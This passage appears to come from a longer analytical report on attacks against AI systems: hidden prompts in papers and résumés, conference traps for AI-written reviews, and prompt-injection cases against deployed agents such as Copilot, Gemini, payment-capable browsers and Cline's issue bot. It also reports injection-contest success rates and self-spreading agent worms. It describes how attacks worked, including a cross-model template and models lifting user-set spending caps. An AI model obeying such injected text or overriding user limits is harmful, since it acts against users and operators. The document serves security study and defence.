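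In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with one of the instructions found on arXiv, which asked for praise and no criticism. They added it to two papers that ICLR had rejected and had GPT-4o review each version five times. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. Every review still listed weaknesses.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4o resisted the instruction, because a model that gives rejected papers 8 out of 10 can hardly raise its scores. The instruction's failure to suppress criticism is stronger evidence. Ye and colleagues had supplied the content of a favourable review, while the instruction from arXiv only demanded one. Collu and colleagues wrote more elaborate instructions, formatted to stand out to the model, and these generally succeeded on 26 rejected papers. The reviewer's request also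 matters, since Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a study in which hidden instructions raised acceptance scores to nearly 100% in the most susceptible models.

### Conferences set traps of their own

The organisers of ICML, another large machine learning conference, learned of the practice after they had chosen the papers for 2025. They found hidden prompts in a handful of accepted papers and reported the authors to the conference's board, but didn't withdraw the papers because the meeting was about a week away. A statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics* page calls such prompts scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were forbidden to use language models. It compares this to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. ICLR's 2026 policy also treats hidden instructions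 to language models as misconduct.

ICML made an exception for prompts meant only to detect whether a reviewer is using a language model, and its organisers used such prompts the following year. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that, for each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident.

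ICML caught 506 reviewers who had used language models to write reviews after agreeing not to. They wrote 795 reviews this way, about 1% of all reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. The detection method catches only careless reviewers who copy a model's output more or less directly, and many reviewers had probably heard about it because it was public for most of the review period.

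The trap is also a large field test of prompt injection. In trials shortly before the deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Adding two harmless phrases to a review is a smaller change than turning a bad review into a good one, so authors who hide requests for praise might succeed less often. But the reviewers' chatbots were clearly following text that the reviewers had not seen.

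NeurIPS, a third large conference, did something similar in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw the hidden text when converting a paper to another format during review. Auer thought the authors were trying to cheat and rejected the paper, then withdrew the objection after finding the same thing in a second paper. A trap for reviewers can thus hurt innocent authors. Auer also objects that the practice treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of machine-written reviews.

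### Where self-presentation becomes an attack

Some authors defended their hidden instructions as traps of the same kind. Lin rejects this because a real trap would use a neutral or absurd instruction, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. Almost all the instructions on arXiv were requests for praise. Lin still avoids calling every author a deliberate cheat, because the near-identical wording suggests that many copied it from one another. Lin prefers the term "questionable research practice".

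Manipulation is harder to identify in résumés. An applicant who learns Python to get a job becomes a better candidate. One who already knows Python and rewrites a résumé to use the advertisement's exact terms only makes a true fact easier to find, and careers advisers recommend doing so. Hiding a list of skills in white text differs because human readers can't see it, but the list may still be true. If keyword software would otherwise have rejected a qualified person for writing "statistical programming" instead of "R", the hidden word corrects the software's mistake.

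This complicates the definition of an adversarial input as one shaped to produce an output that the operator does not want. A hidden word produces an unwanted output only if the applicant who uses it is unqualified. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by counting any deliberate concealment as malicious, without checking whether the claims were true. That is sensible for a detector, which can't check them, but it means that their 1% may include qualified applicants.

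Concealment is a useful test for manipulation because recruiters can question only the claims they can see. An instruction to the model is even worse because it offers no evidence about the applicant, true or false.

A ban on hidden text would still allow open manipulation. Ye and colleagues found that models' reviews were 4.5 times as consistent with the limitations authors had disclosed as human reviews were. An author could therefore disclose a few minor faults and expect a model to repeat those instead of finding serious ones. Some conferences encourage authors to disclose limitations, so no rule could easily forbid this. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) makes the same point about revisions that change only a paper's presentation. These methods are gaming in Hardt and colleagues' sense, but a ban on them would also prohibit good writing.

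Medical billing has the same grey area, though the evidence is thinner. In 2019 Samuel Finlayson and colleagues argued from incentives, warning in *Science* that doctors and hospitals have a financial motive to manipulate the automated systems that insurers use to decide claims. Clusmann and colleagues (2025), as Baxi and colleagues note, studied prompt injection against models that interpret images and text in cancer medicine. Such experiments can show that an attack is possible, but not that patients or doctors attempt it.

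### Common attackers with simple methods

The résumé figures cast doubt on the idea that hardly anyone attacks machine learning systems in practice. At a rate of 1%, an employer with 1,000 applicants should expect about ten résumés with hidden text. People hid text in résumés for years before researchers measured it, which supports the earlier warning that a short list of reported incidents is a poor guide to how many there are. Hidden prompts in research papers seem much rarer, but nobody has searched the submissions to most conferences.

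The same figures fit the claim that real attackers use simple methods. Job applicants copy keywords and turn them white, and authors paste in a sentence someone else wrote. These attempts take so little effort that they can be worth making even if they rarely work, provided that getting caught is unlikely or the penalty is small. ICML increased the penalty for reviewers when it rejected 497 papers. For job applicants, the usual penalty is probably a rejection they might have received anyway.

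Simple defences can also work against simple attacks. Under Raff and colleagues' break-even formula, the anti-cheating rule that Mu and colleagues tried would be hard to justify at an attack rate of 1% if all errors counted equally. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page has much smaller drawbacks and needs no change to the screening model. An employer could also give the model only the text that a person can see, which would keep out hidden keywords.

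Neither measure would help with what Baxi and colleagues found, because DeepSeek-V3.2 received the self-praise as ordinary text and would presumably have rewarded it just as much in plain black type. A recruiter who saw the self-praise would probably ignore it or think less of the applicant. Lin describes one arrangement that leaves decisions to people. Starting with its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has given every submitted paper an AI review, which contains no score, alongside the human ones.

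## What injected instructions have made deployed agents do

A manipulated ranking of résumés does harm only when somebody acts on it. An agent can act on its own output, because its developers have connected the language model to tools that send messages, spend money or run code. Researchers and security companies described many attacks on such agents in 2025 and 2026, but only a few cases have confirmed victims. The others include attacks that researchers made on live products from their own accounts, which prove that an attack is possible, and hidden instructions that security companies found on public web pages, which prove that somebody is attempting one.

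Four of the cases have a detailed public account of both the attack and the remedy.

| Product and kind of evidence | Where the text sat | What the agent did | Who was harmed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 (demonstration) | An email | Put private data into the web address of an image | Nobody, as far as Microsoft knows | Microsoft changed the software on its servers |
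| Google's Gemini assistants, 2025 (demonstration) | A calendar invitation, email or shared document | Opened windows, switched on a boiler, started a video stream | Nobody, since the researchers attacked themselves | Google added confirmations, link checks and detectors |
| Agents able to make payments, 2026 (attempt) | A hidden part of a web page | Bought a worthless licence key, in a test | No confirmed victim | Security researchers advise human approval of every payment |
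| Cline's bot for sorting bug reports, 2026 (victims) | The title of a bug report | Ran a stranger's code | People whose computers installed unwanted software | Cline removed the bot and replaced its publishing keys |

### Demonstrations on live products

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office software, and named it EchoLeak. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, the attacker only had to send an email to an employee at a company that used Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions led Copilot to include an image in its answer, with confidential details written into the image's web address. The chat window then tried to load the image without the employee clicking on anything, and this request sent the details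 to the attacker.

Microsoft had three defences against this attack on Copilot, and each had a gap. A detector for injected instructions missed the text because it read like a request to the human recipient. A filter that removed outside links did not recognise one way of writing them. The chat window loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch other addresses on request. The data leaked through the feature for displaying images. A list of Copilot's tools would have made it look unable to leak anything, because it could not send email.

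Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate only in that it targeted a real product.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. In a typical attack, the attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user later asks about the day's meetings, the assistant reads the invitation, and the instructions influence its behavior for the rest of the conversation. The researchers made assistants on their own accounts open the windows and start the boiler in an apartment, delete calendar events, reveal the user's location and stream the user's video over Zoom.

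The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, on a scale adapted from car security. The scale measures likelihood as the average of six scores from 0 to 3. An attack that takes only a laptop, little skill and less than a day's work, and can start at any time, scores 3 on four of the six. If it also needs the victim's email address and a routine question from the victim, it scores 2 on each of the other two. The average is (4 × 3 + 2 × 2)/6, or about 2.7, which the scale calls very likely. Opening a window counts as severe because a burglar could climb in, so an attack that does this and is very likely is rated very high risk. The 73% therefore reflects how easy and serious the attacks would be, and is little evidence of how many people attempt them.

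In its reply, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its released products. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

A bank's AI assistant can do harm even without permission to move money. Thomas Vissers and Tim Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), they describe sending a customer of the online bank bunq a €0.02 transfer with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it could present a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app. A customer who trusted the message might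 then move money for the attacker.

### Attempts in the wild

In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, described websites with hidden text intended to make AI agents spend money. One site posed as documentation for programming software. Its hidden text told agents to fix an error by buying a licence key for about $3, and explained how to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. The visible page made the same false offer to human programmers.

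Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make simulated payments without a spending limit, and ran it with 26 language models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler also tested the models on a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged the site genuine in one version of the test, but no model did so when it could also see the real DeBank site.

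Nobody has shown that an agent outside a test ever paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so the payments probably had another source. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that the campaign caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report contains no evidence of them.

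The low price may be deliberate. Amit Banker of Zscaler suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that payments of $1 to $5 would escape fraud alerts and fit within an agent's usual spending limit. If 4 in 26 visiting agents paid $3, 1,000 visits would bring in about $460, and no victim would lose enough to investigate. The actual total would probably be much lower, since most agents that read web pages cannot make payments.

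Fraudsters have also added hidden text to older schemes. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails asked financial controllers to pay invoices of around $88,000 and contained invisible instructions for any AI agent reading the mailbox. As on the fake documentation page, the hidden text gave the fraudsters a second chance to succeed with almost no extra effort.

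Larger counts of such attempts are harder to interpret. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injected instructions, or one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that visitors never see. Many came from marketers and site owners who wanted AI tools to describe them favourably, which is closer to hiding keywords in a résumé than to theft. The report also cites ten cases, verified in other research, that were aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys.

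Check Point Research also reports that detections of long malicious inputs by its own security products rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything the products observed, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. The company reads this as a sign that indirect prompt injection has become an operational threat, because a long input is more likely to contain a web page or document. However, the figures do not separate instructions planted in a document from long malicious prompts that a user typed or pasted in.

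A detection means only that a program flagged some text. The text may not be an attack, the model may have ignored it, or the agent may have had no tool that could do harm. False alarms alone could account for most of a 1% detection rate. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 0.9% of harmless inputs. It will flag about 0.99% of all inputs, and only one flag in eleven will be correct. Detections can also rise without an increase in attackers. Check Point reports that companies were giving agents more long documents to read over the same period. The count also leaves out every attack that the detector missed.

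### Attacks with victims

In December 2025 Cline, which makes an AI tool for programmers, set up a bot to sort its GitHub issues, the problem reports that anybody can file on the code-sharing site. The bot pasted the title of each issue into a prompt for Anthropic's Claude, which could run commands on a temporary machine. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed that an attacker could write a title instructing Claude to install a supposed helper program, which then ran whatever code the attacker had put in it.

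According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the bot could read the company's code and write on issues but could not change the code. However, its temporary machine shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published a test version of the software each night. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and copy the keys that Cline used to publish releases.

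Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach Cline. The company acted on 9 February, within half an hour of Khan publishing the details. It removed the bot and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed key active. On 17 February someone used that key to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on users' computers. Within about eight hours, Cline had published a clean version and revoked the key.

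The people who installed that version are confirmed victims, though the harm to them was slight. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data. The damage was small because the intruder chose to publish a harmless program when they could have published malware, not because Cline's defences limited it.

It is less certain that the intruder got in through an injected instruction. Khan calls the bot the most obvious path but not a proven one. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states more definitely that the intruder found Khan's publicly visible test of the attack before Khan had announced it, then used the same method. Two ordinary failures also contributed. The attack would have failed if Cline had answered the first report or deleted the right key.

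A case from May 2026 involved much more money. xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X, and a separate program, Bankrbot, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in posts. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), another AI-generated entry, an attacker used a message in Morse code to make the two systems transfer 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a wallet linked to Grok.

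According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, a preliminary step widened the wallet's transfer privileges. Grok then translated the Morse code into plain English in a public reply that mentioned Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order. The attacker's post was gone when CryptoSlate looked for it, so its exact wording is unconfirmed. If the account is right, Grok did little more than translate a message, which is usually harmless, and the loss occurred because Bankrbot accepted Grok's reply as authority to spend.

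### What 272,000 attempts measured

These cases don't show how often injected instructions work. The best measurement comes from a late 2025 contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The AI security company Gray Swan AI ran it with help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models, whose names the organisers hid.

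Each scenario placed an agent in the middle of an ordinary task, such as sorting a user's email, and let the contestant write part of one item that the agent was about to read. To succeed, the contestant usually had to get the agent to take a particular harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, without hinting at it to the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

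Contestants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648, or 3.2%, succeeded. The success rate was 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Kimi K2, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly equal scores on a difficult science test despite their different success rates, and across all the models the correlation between ability and resistance was weak enough to be due to chance.

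The size of the gap between the weakest and the strongest model depends on how one counts.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Success rate when the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model | 45% | 2.5% |

The choice of measure also affects comparisons between contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate is 8.5% when counting attempts and 100% when counting scenarios, so the rates near 100% that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported for an earlier contest do not mean that models improved thirtyfold within a year.

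Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single injected text. Contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. The organisers also switched off the filters that companies normally use with their models, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Real attackers usually have less information and face more obstacles.

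In other respects the rates are too low. They include beginners' failed experiments, whereas a real attacker can test many versions in private and send only the best. They also exclude attacks that the agent revealed in its reply, though a user who is told about an unwanted payment has still lost the money. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because only about 53% of those also passed the concealment test.

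An average can also hide large differences between situations. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 325 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, all 325 would fail in a given scenario with probability 0.995³²⁵, or about 20%. That would leave around 7 of the 37 scenarios with no successful attack, but 24 had none. Contestants did not spread their efforts evenly, which may explain part of the difference, but the model was probably also much weaker in some situations than in others. A company that uses it cannot assume its own product has the average risk.

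Attackers do not need to know which model a product uses. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, succeeded with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios (four of them from a trial round) and on nine models. Attackers therefore benefit from developing a text against the most resistant model available and then using it everywhere.

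### The model or its permissions

Cline's bot ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest. When Khan tested the attack on a copy of Cline's setup, the model ran the planted code every time. Khan does not give the number of tests, but the result is compatible with a 0.5% average. The title looked like a routine error message, and installing a program is a normal step for an agent that works with code. The attacker also did not need to deceive a user, because nobody was reading the bot's replies as it worked.

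A more resistant model might have refused, but a bot unable to run commands could not have installed anything. Cline likewise writes that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", and it now plans to make any such automation read-only.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, in July 2026. Another browser extension could forge a user's click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. The assistant's ordinary code failed to check whether the click was real, so this was not prompt injection. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, but critical if the user had switched on the "Act without asking" setting, so the added permission alone raised the rating for the same model and flaw.

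Susceptibility still affects how often an attack works. On Zscaler's fake documentation page, all 26 models had the same ability to pay, but 22 did not pay. If n is the number of attempts, p the chance that the model follows the injected instructions and D the damage when it does, the expected loss is n × p × D. Going by the contest's averages, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 would divide p by 17. Removing Cline's command access would have reduced D from the theft of publishing keys to a badly sorted bug report.

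The severity of these cases was therefore more closely related to the agent's permissions than to the model's susceptibility. The evidence for this is limited, because researchers tend to examine agents with broad powers and publicise the worst results. A proper test would run the same attacks on several models at several levels of permission. The cases also show a practical difficulty, since an agent can often do more than its official permissions suggest. Copilot could not send email and Cline's bot could not change code, yet each could indirectly cause a serious leak.

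A limit also has to be one that the agent cannot change. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that in a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten leading models bypassed policies that users had set and lifted their own spending caps. A cap that the model can raise depends on the model's judgement, which the attacker is trying to manipulate.

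## Whether one manipulated input can disrupt many systems

When Bankrbot acted on Grok's public reply, a manipulated message passed through one system and caused damage in another. Similar failures could affect more systems in two ways. Many systems may read the same false input at once, as trading programs do when a headline appears. Or each affected system may cause errors in the next, so the disturbance continues after the attacker has stopped. Evidence of both comes from stock markets, traffic and networks of language-model agents, although much of the market and traffic software whose workings are known follows fixed rules and does not learn.

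### Fake orders on the day of a crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that no news could explain the movement. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

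US regulators blamed the Flash Crash on nervous markets and one very large automated sale. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their report. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

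Under this rule, the program's own sales could lead it to sell more. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, although nobody new wants to buy. Something like this seems to have happened. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the finding that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, passed 27,000 contracts among themselves within seconds, about 49% of the volume. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders and other short-term intermediaries never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

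Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, was manipulating the same market that day by spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) describes the method in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). A program kept four to six very large sell orders slightly above the lowest price on offer and moved them whenever the market moved. It changed its orders more than 81,000 times that day but sold only 81 contracts. The orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders.

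Whether the fake orders helped cause the crash is still disputed. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, which regulators had linked to the disappearance of buyers. But Aldrich and colleagues, who examined the whole list of orders millisecond by millisecond, think it "highly unlikely" that the fake orders caused the crash. Imbalances as far from the current price as his had almost no relation to later price movements. The timing also fits poorly with the government's account, because Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the plunge began.

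Aldrich and colleagues cannot rule out that some trading programs monitored such imbalances and withdrew because of them, since outsiders do not know how those programs worked. The original inquiry did not settle the question either. James Moser, who oversaw it as the CFTC's acting chief economist, later said that investigators had not looked for spoofing (Treasury & Risk, 2015).

The better-supported cause is therefore a genuine order, badly executed in a nervous market. The fund's program and Sarao's both followed simple rules, and there is no public evidence that machine learning was involved. That makes the crash weak evidence that an attacker can deliberately set off such a chain of automated selling. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the fake orders did trigger the crash, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

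### What a trading pause can do

The E-mini stopped falling when trading resumed after an automatic five-second halt. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell once the price drops to a chosen level, so one sale can trigger the next. The Chicago exchange's software halts trading when such a chain threatens to move the E-mini too far. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. The halt began at 2:45:28, when outstanding buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

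CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to come back. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. Reports of trades in a major share fund had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were labeled as delayed, and the recovery began soon after. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the pause may also have been necessary.

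The pause did not protect individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some sellers got "stub quotes", placeholder bids at prices such as one cent. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a single share on all markets, and moved to abolish stub quotes, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash*.

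A circuit breaker interrupts a loop in which selling causes more selling. The pause gives people time to check whether a suspicious headline is true, which the circuit breaker cannot do itself.

### Two false headlines

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1%, and quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The plunge lasted three minutes and briefly erased $136.5 billion of the S&P 500's value, according to Reuters data cited in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The hack followed phishing attempts on the AP's network, so the hackers may have got in by deceiving an employee.

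Programs that scan the news treated the tweet as true and sold automatically, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited by Scientific American. Nobody has published what share of the selling was automatic. It is also unclear whether the programs had learned to interpret news or only matched words such as "explosion". Despite those gaps, this is the clearest market case of a deliberate falsehood triggering many automated systems at once.

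A larger swing, on 7 April 2025, apparently began with a mistake. Posts on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs, but Hassett had only given a noncommittal answer in an interview. The S&P 500 rose by more than 7%, then lost nearly all of the gain once the White House denied the report (Roberts, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*, 2025). The swing lasted about 30 minutes (Axios, *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report*, 2025), and the value gained and lost was an estimated $2.4 trillion (Jones, 2025).

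High-frequency trading again played a part, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. But people also spread the claim. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, found that X accounts had exaggerated Hassett's reply and that presenters on the business channel CNBC, who could have stopped the claim, repeated it before the channel corrected it.

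The 2025 headline moved almost 18 times as much money as the 2013 tweet, though both were at most a sentence long. This was probably largely because investors in 2025 were desperate for good news about tariffs. An attacker would therefore need a plausible claim at the right moment. Both market movements ended within about half an hour, but people who traded at the wrong price still lost money, and an attacker who had placed bets beforehand could have profited in minutes.

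### One car at a junction

Traffic systems also combine reports from many sources. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues tested what one source could do by sending false reports. They attacked I-SIG, software sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that sets traffic lights using the positions and speeds that cars broadcast by radio. In trials at real junctions, I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6%.

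In simulation, one car that broadcast false data about itself raised total delay by as much as 68.1%. The traffic signal system I-SIG had cut delay by 26.6%, so in the worst case the attack left delay 23.4% higher than it was without the system (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

I-SIG plans the lights with dynamic programming, an exact optimisation method, rather than a learned model. It searches for the sequence with the least delay. But roadside computers are slow, so by default it plans only two stages ahead, and its first objective is to leave as few cars as possible without a green light. A car that falsely reports a late arrival can make the planner hold one light green while real cars wait at the others.

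Planning five stages ahead almost eliminates this problem, because a late car can get a later green light. However, the system must estimate the positions of cars without transmitters, and the attacking car's false report can add dozens of nonexistent cars to that estimate. The table shows how much total delay rose in a simulation of a real junction, using traffic that the researchers filmed and counted.

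| Cars with transmitters | Planning two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The better planner was much more vulnerable when some cars lacked transmitters, which Chen and colleagues expect to be the case for decades. Cars that missed one green light could also miss the next, and the queue to turn left eventually outgrew its lane and blocked the lanes beside it. During one such jam, about 22% of drivers needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

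Digital signatures on the messages would not prevent the attack, since they prove which car sent a report but not that the report is true. According to the FAQ *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, one car can attack only one junction, so jamming a wider area would take a group. In this study, one input to a single controller disrupted hundreds of drivers' journeys, but nobody tested whether the jam would spread to the next junction.

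### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In early 2020 the artist Simon Weckert slowly pulled a handcart holding 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed traffic jams on nearly empty streets. According to CNN, Weckert said the stunt had rerouted drivers, but there is no count of how many. Google did not dispute the result in its reply.

Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) explains that the fake jam appeared only while the cart was moving and the street was otherwise empty. If a single vehicle passed at normal speed, Maps showed normal traffic again despite the 99 false reports. The nonexistent cars in I-SIG's estimates similarly did most harm when the system lacked direct reports from real cars. Such attacks are easier when the system receives little accurate data.

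### Text that copies itself

Injected text can spread between language-model agents if it gets each agent to repeat it. An early demonstration was Morris II, a worm built by Cohen and colleagues (2024) that passed from one person's AI assistant to another's, for example by email. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this in groups of agents that share a task. When each agent saw only part of the conversation, text that copied itself could spread further than text that did not, which had trouble getting past the second agent. GPT-4o ignored such self-copying text more often than the older GPT-3.5, but it carried out the instructions more accurately when it complied.

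Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town of 10 to 50 agents that chatted in random pairs, with one compromised from the start. The text reached every agent in about five rounds in a town of 10 and about 11 rounds in a town of 50. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them, and the attack manipulated that rating. Without the manipulation, the agents soon stopped recalling the text and the number of compromised agents fell to zero.

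### Five contacts and a threshold

Whether such text spreads or dies out depends on a simple product. If a compromised agent reaches c others and each yields with probability p, it compromises

R = c × p

others on average. Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number. With five contacts and p = 0.15, R is 0.75. The first agent compromises 0.75 others on average, those compromise 0.75² or 0.56 more, and the expected total, counting the first agent, is

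1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) = 4.

With p = 0.25, R is 1.25, so each round compromises on average a quarter more agents than the last. After ten rounds the expected total is about 43, if there are enough agents left to compromise.

Even above the threshold, an outbreak can die out by chance. With five independent contacts and p = 0.25, an outbreak that starts from one agent dies out about 55% of the time. If an attacker starts five separate outbreaks, the chance that all of them die out is only 5%.

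The result also depends on which success rate one uses for p. In the 2025 contest described earlier, 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, which would give R = 0.43 with five contacts. Attacks that had already worked on some model succeeded against it 45% of the time, which would give R = 2.3. The second rate is more relevant because an attacker would surely send a text that had already worked, but neither rate measures spreading, since the contestants' texts did not have to make the model copy them.

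*AgentWorm* (2026) measured spreading more directly, in 2,250 trials on five models. To infect an agent, the malicious text had to get into a file of standing instructions that the agent reads whenever it starts. On average, 23% of trials failed at that step. Once the text was in the file, it was still there after five restarts. Some agents stored the text without acting on it, so a filter that blocks only harmful actions would leave the text in those agents. In chains of up to five further agents, two of the attack methods reached more than four on average, because they passed on a link or a file instead of relying on a model to repeat the text exactly.

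*AgentWorm* estimates R, the average number of agents each infected agent infects, at between 2.0 and 4.2 by multiplying its success rates by five contacts. If each agent had only one contact, the same rates would give an R of 0.4 to 0.84, and every outbreak would eventually die out. A company may therefore gain as much from limiting which agents can write to one another as from finding a more resistant model.

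*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) instead counted how many others each compromised agent went on to compromise (R). R fell below 1 as fewer uncompromised agents remained, as it would in any closed group. If R starts at 1.25, for example, it drops to 1 once a fifth of an agent's contacts are already compromised. A few agents did most of the spreading. The longest chain of transmission came from one of the less susceptible models, so a lower success rate does not rule out a long chain given enough agents and time.

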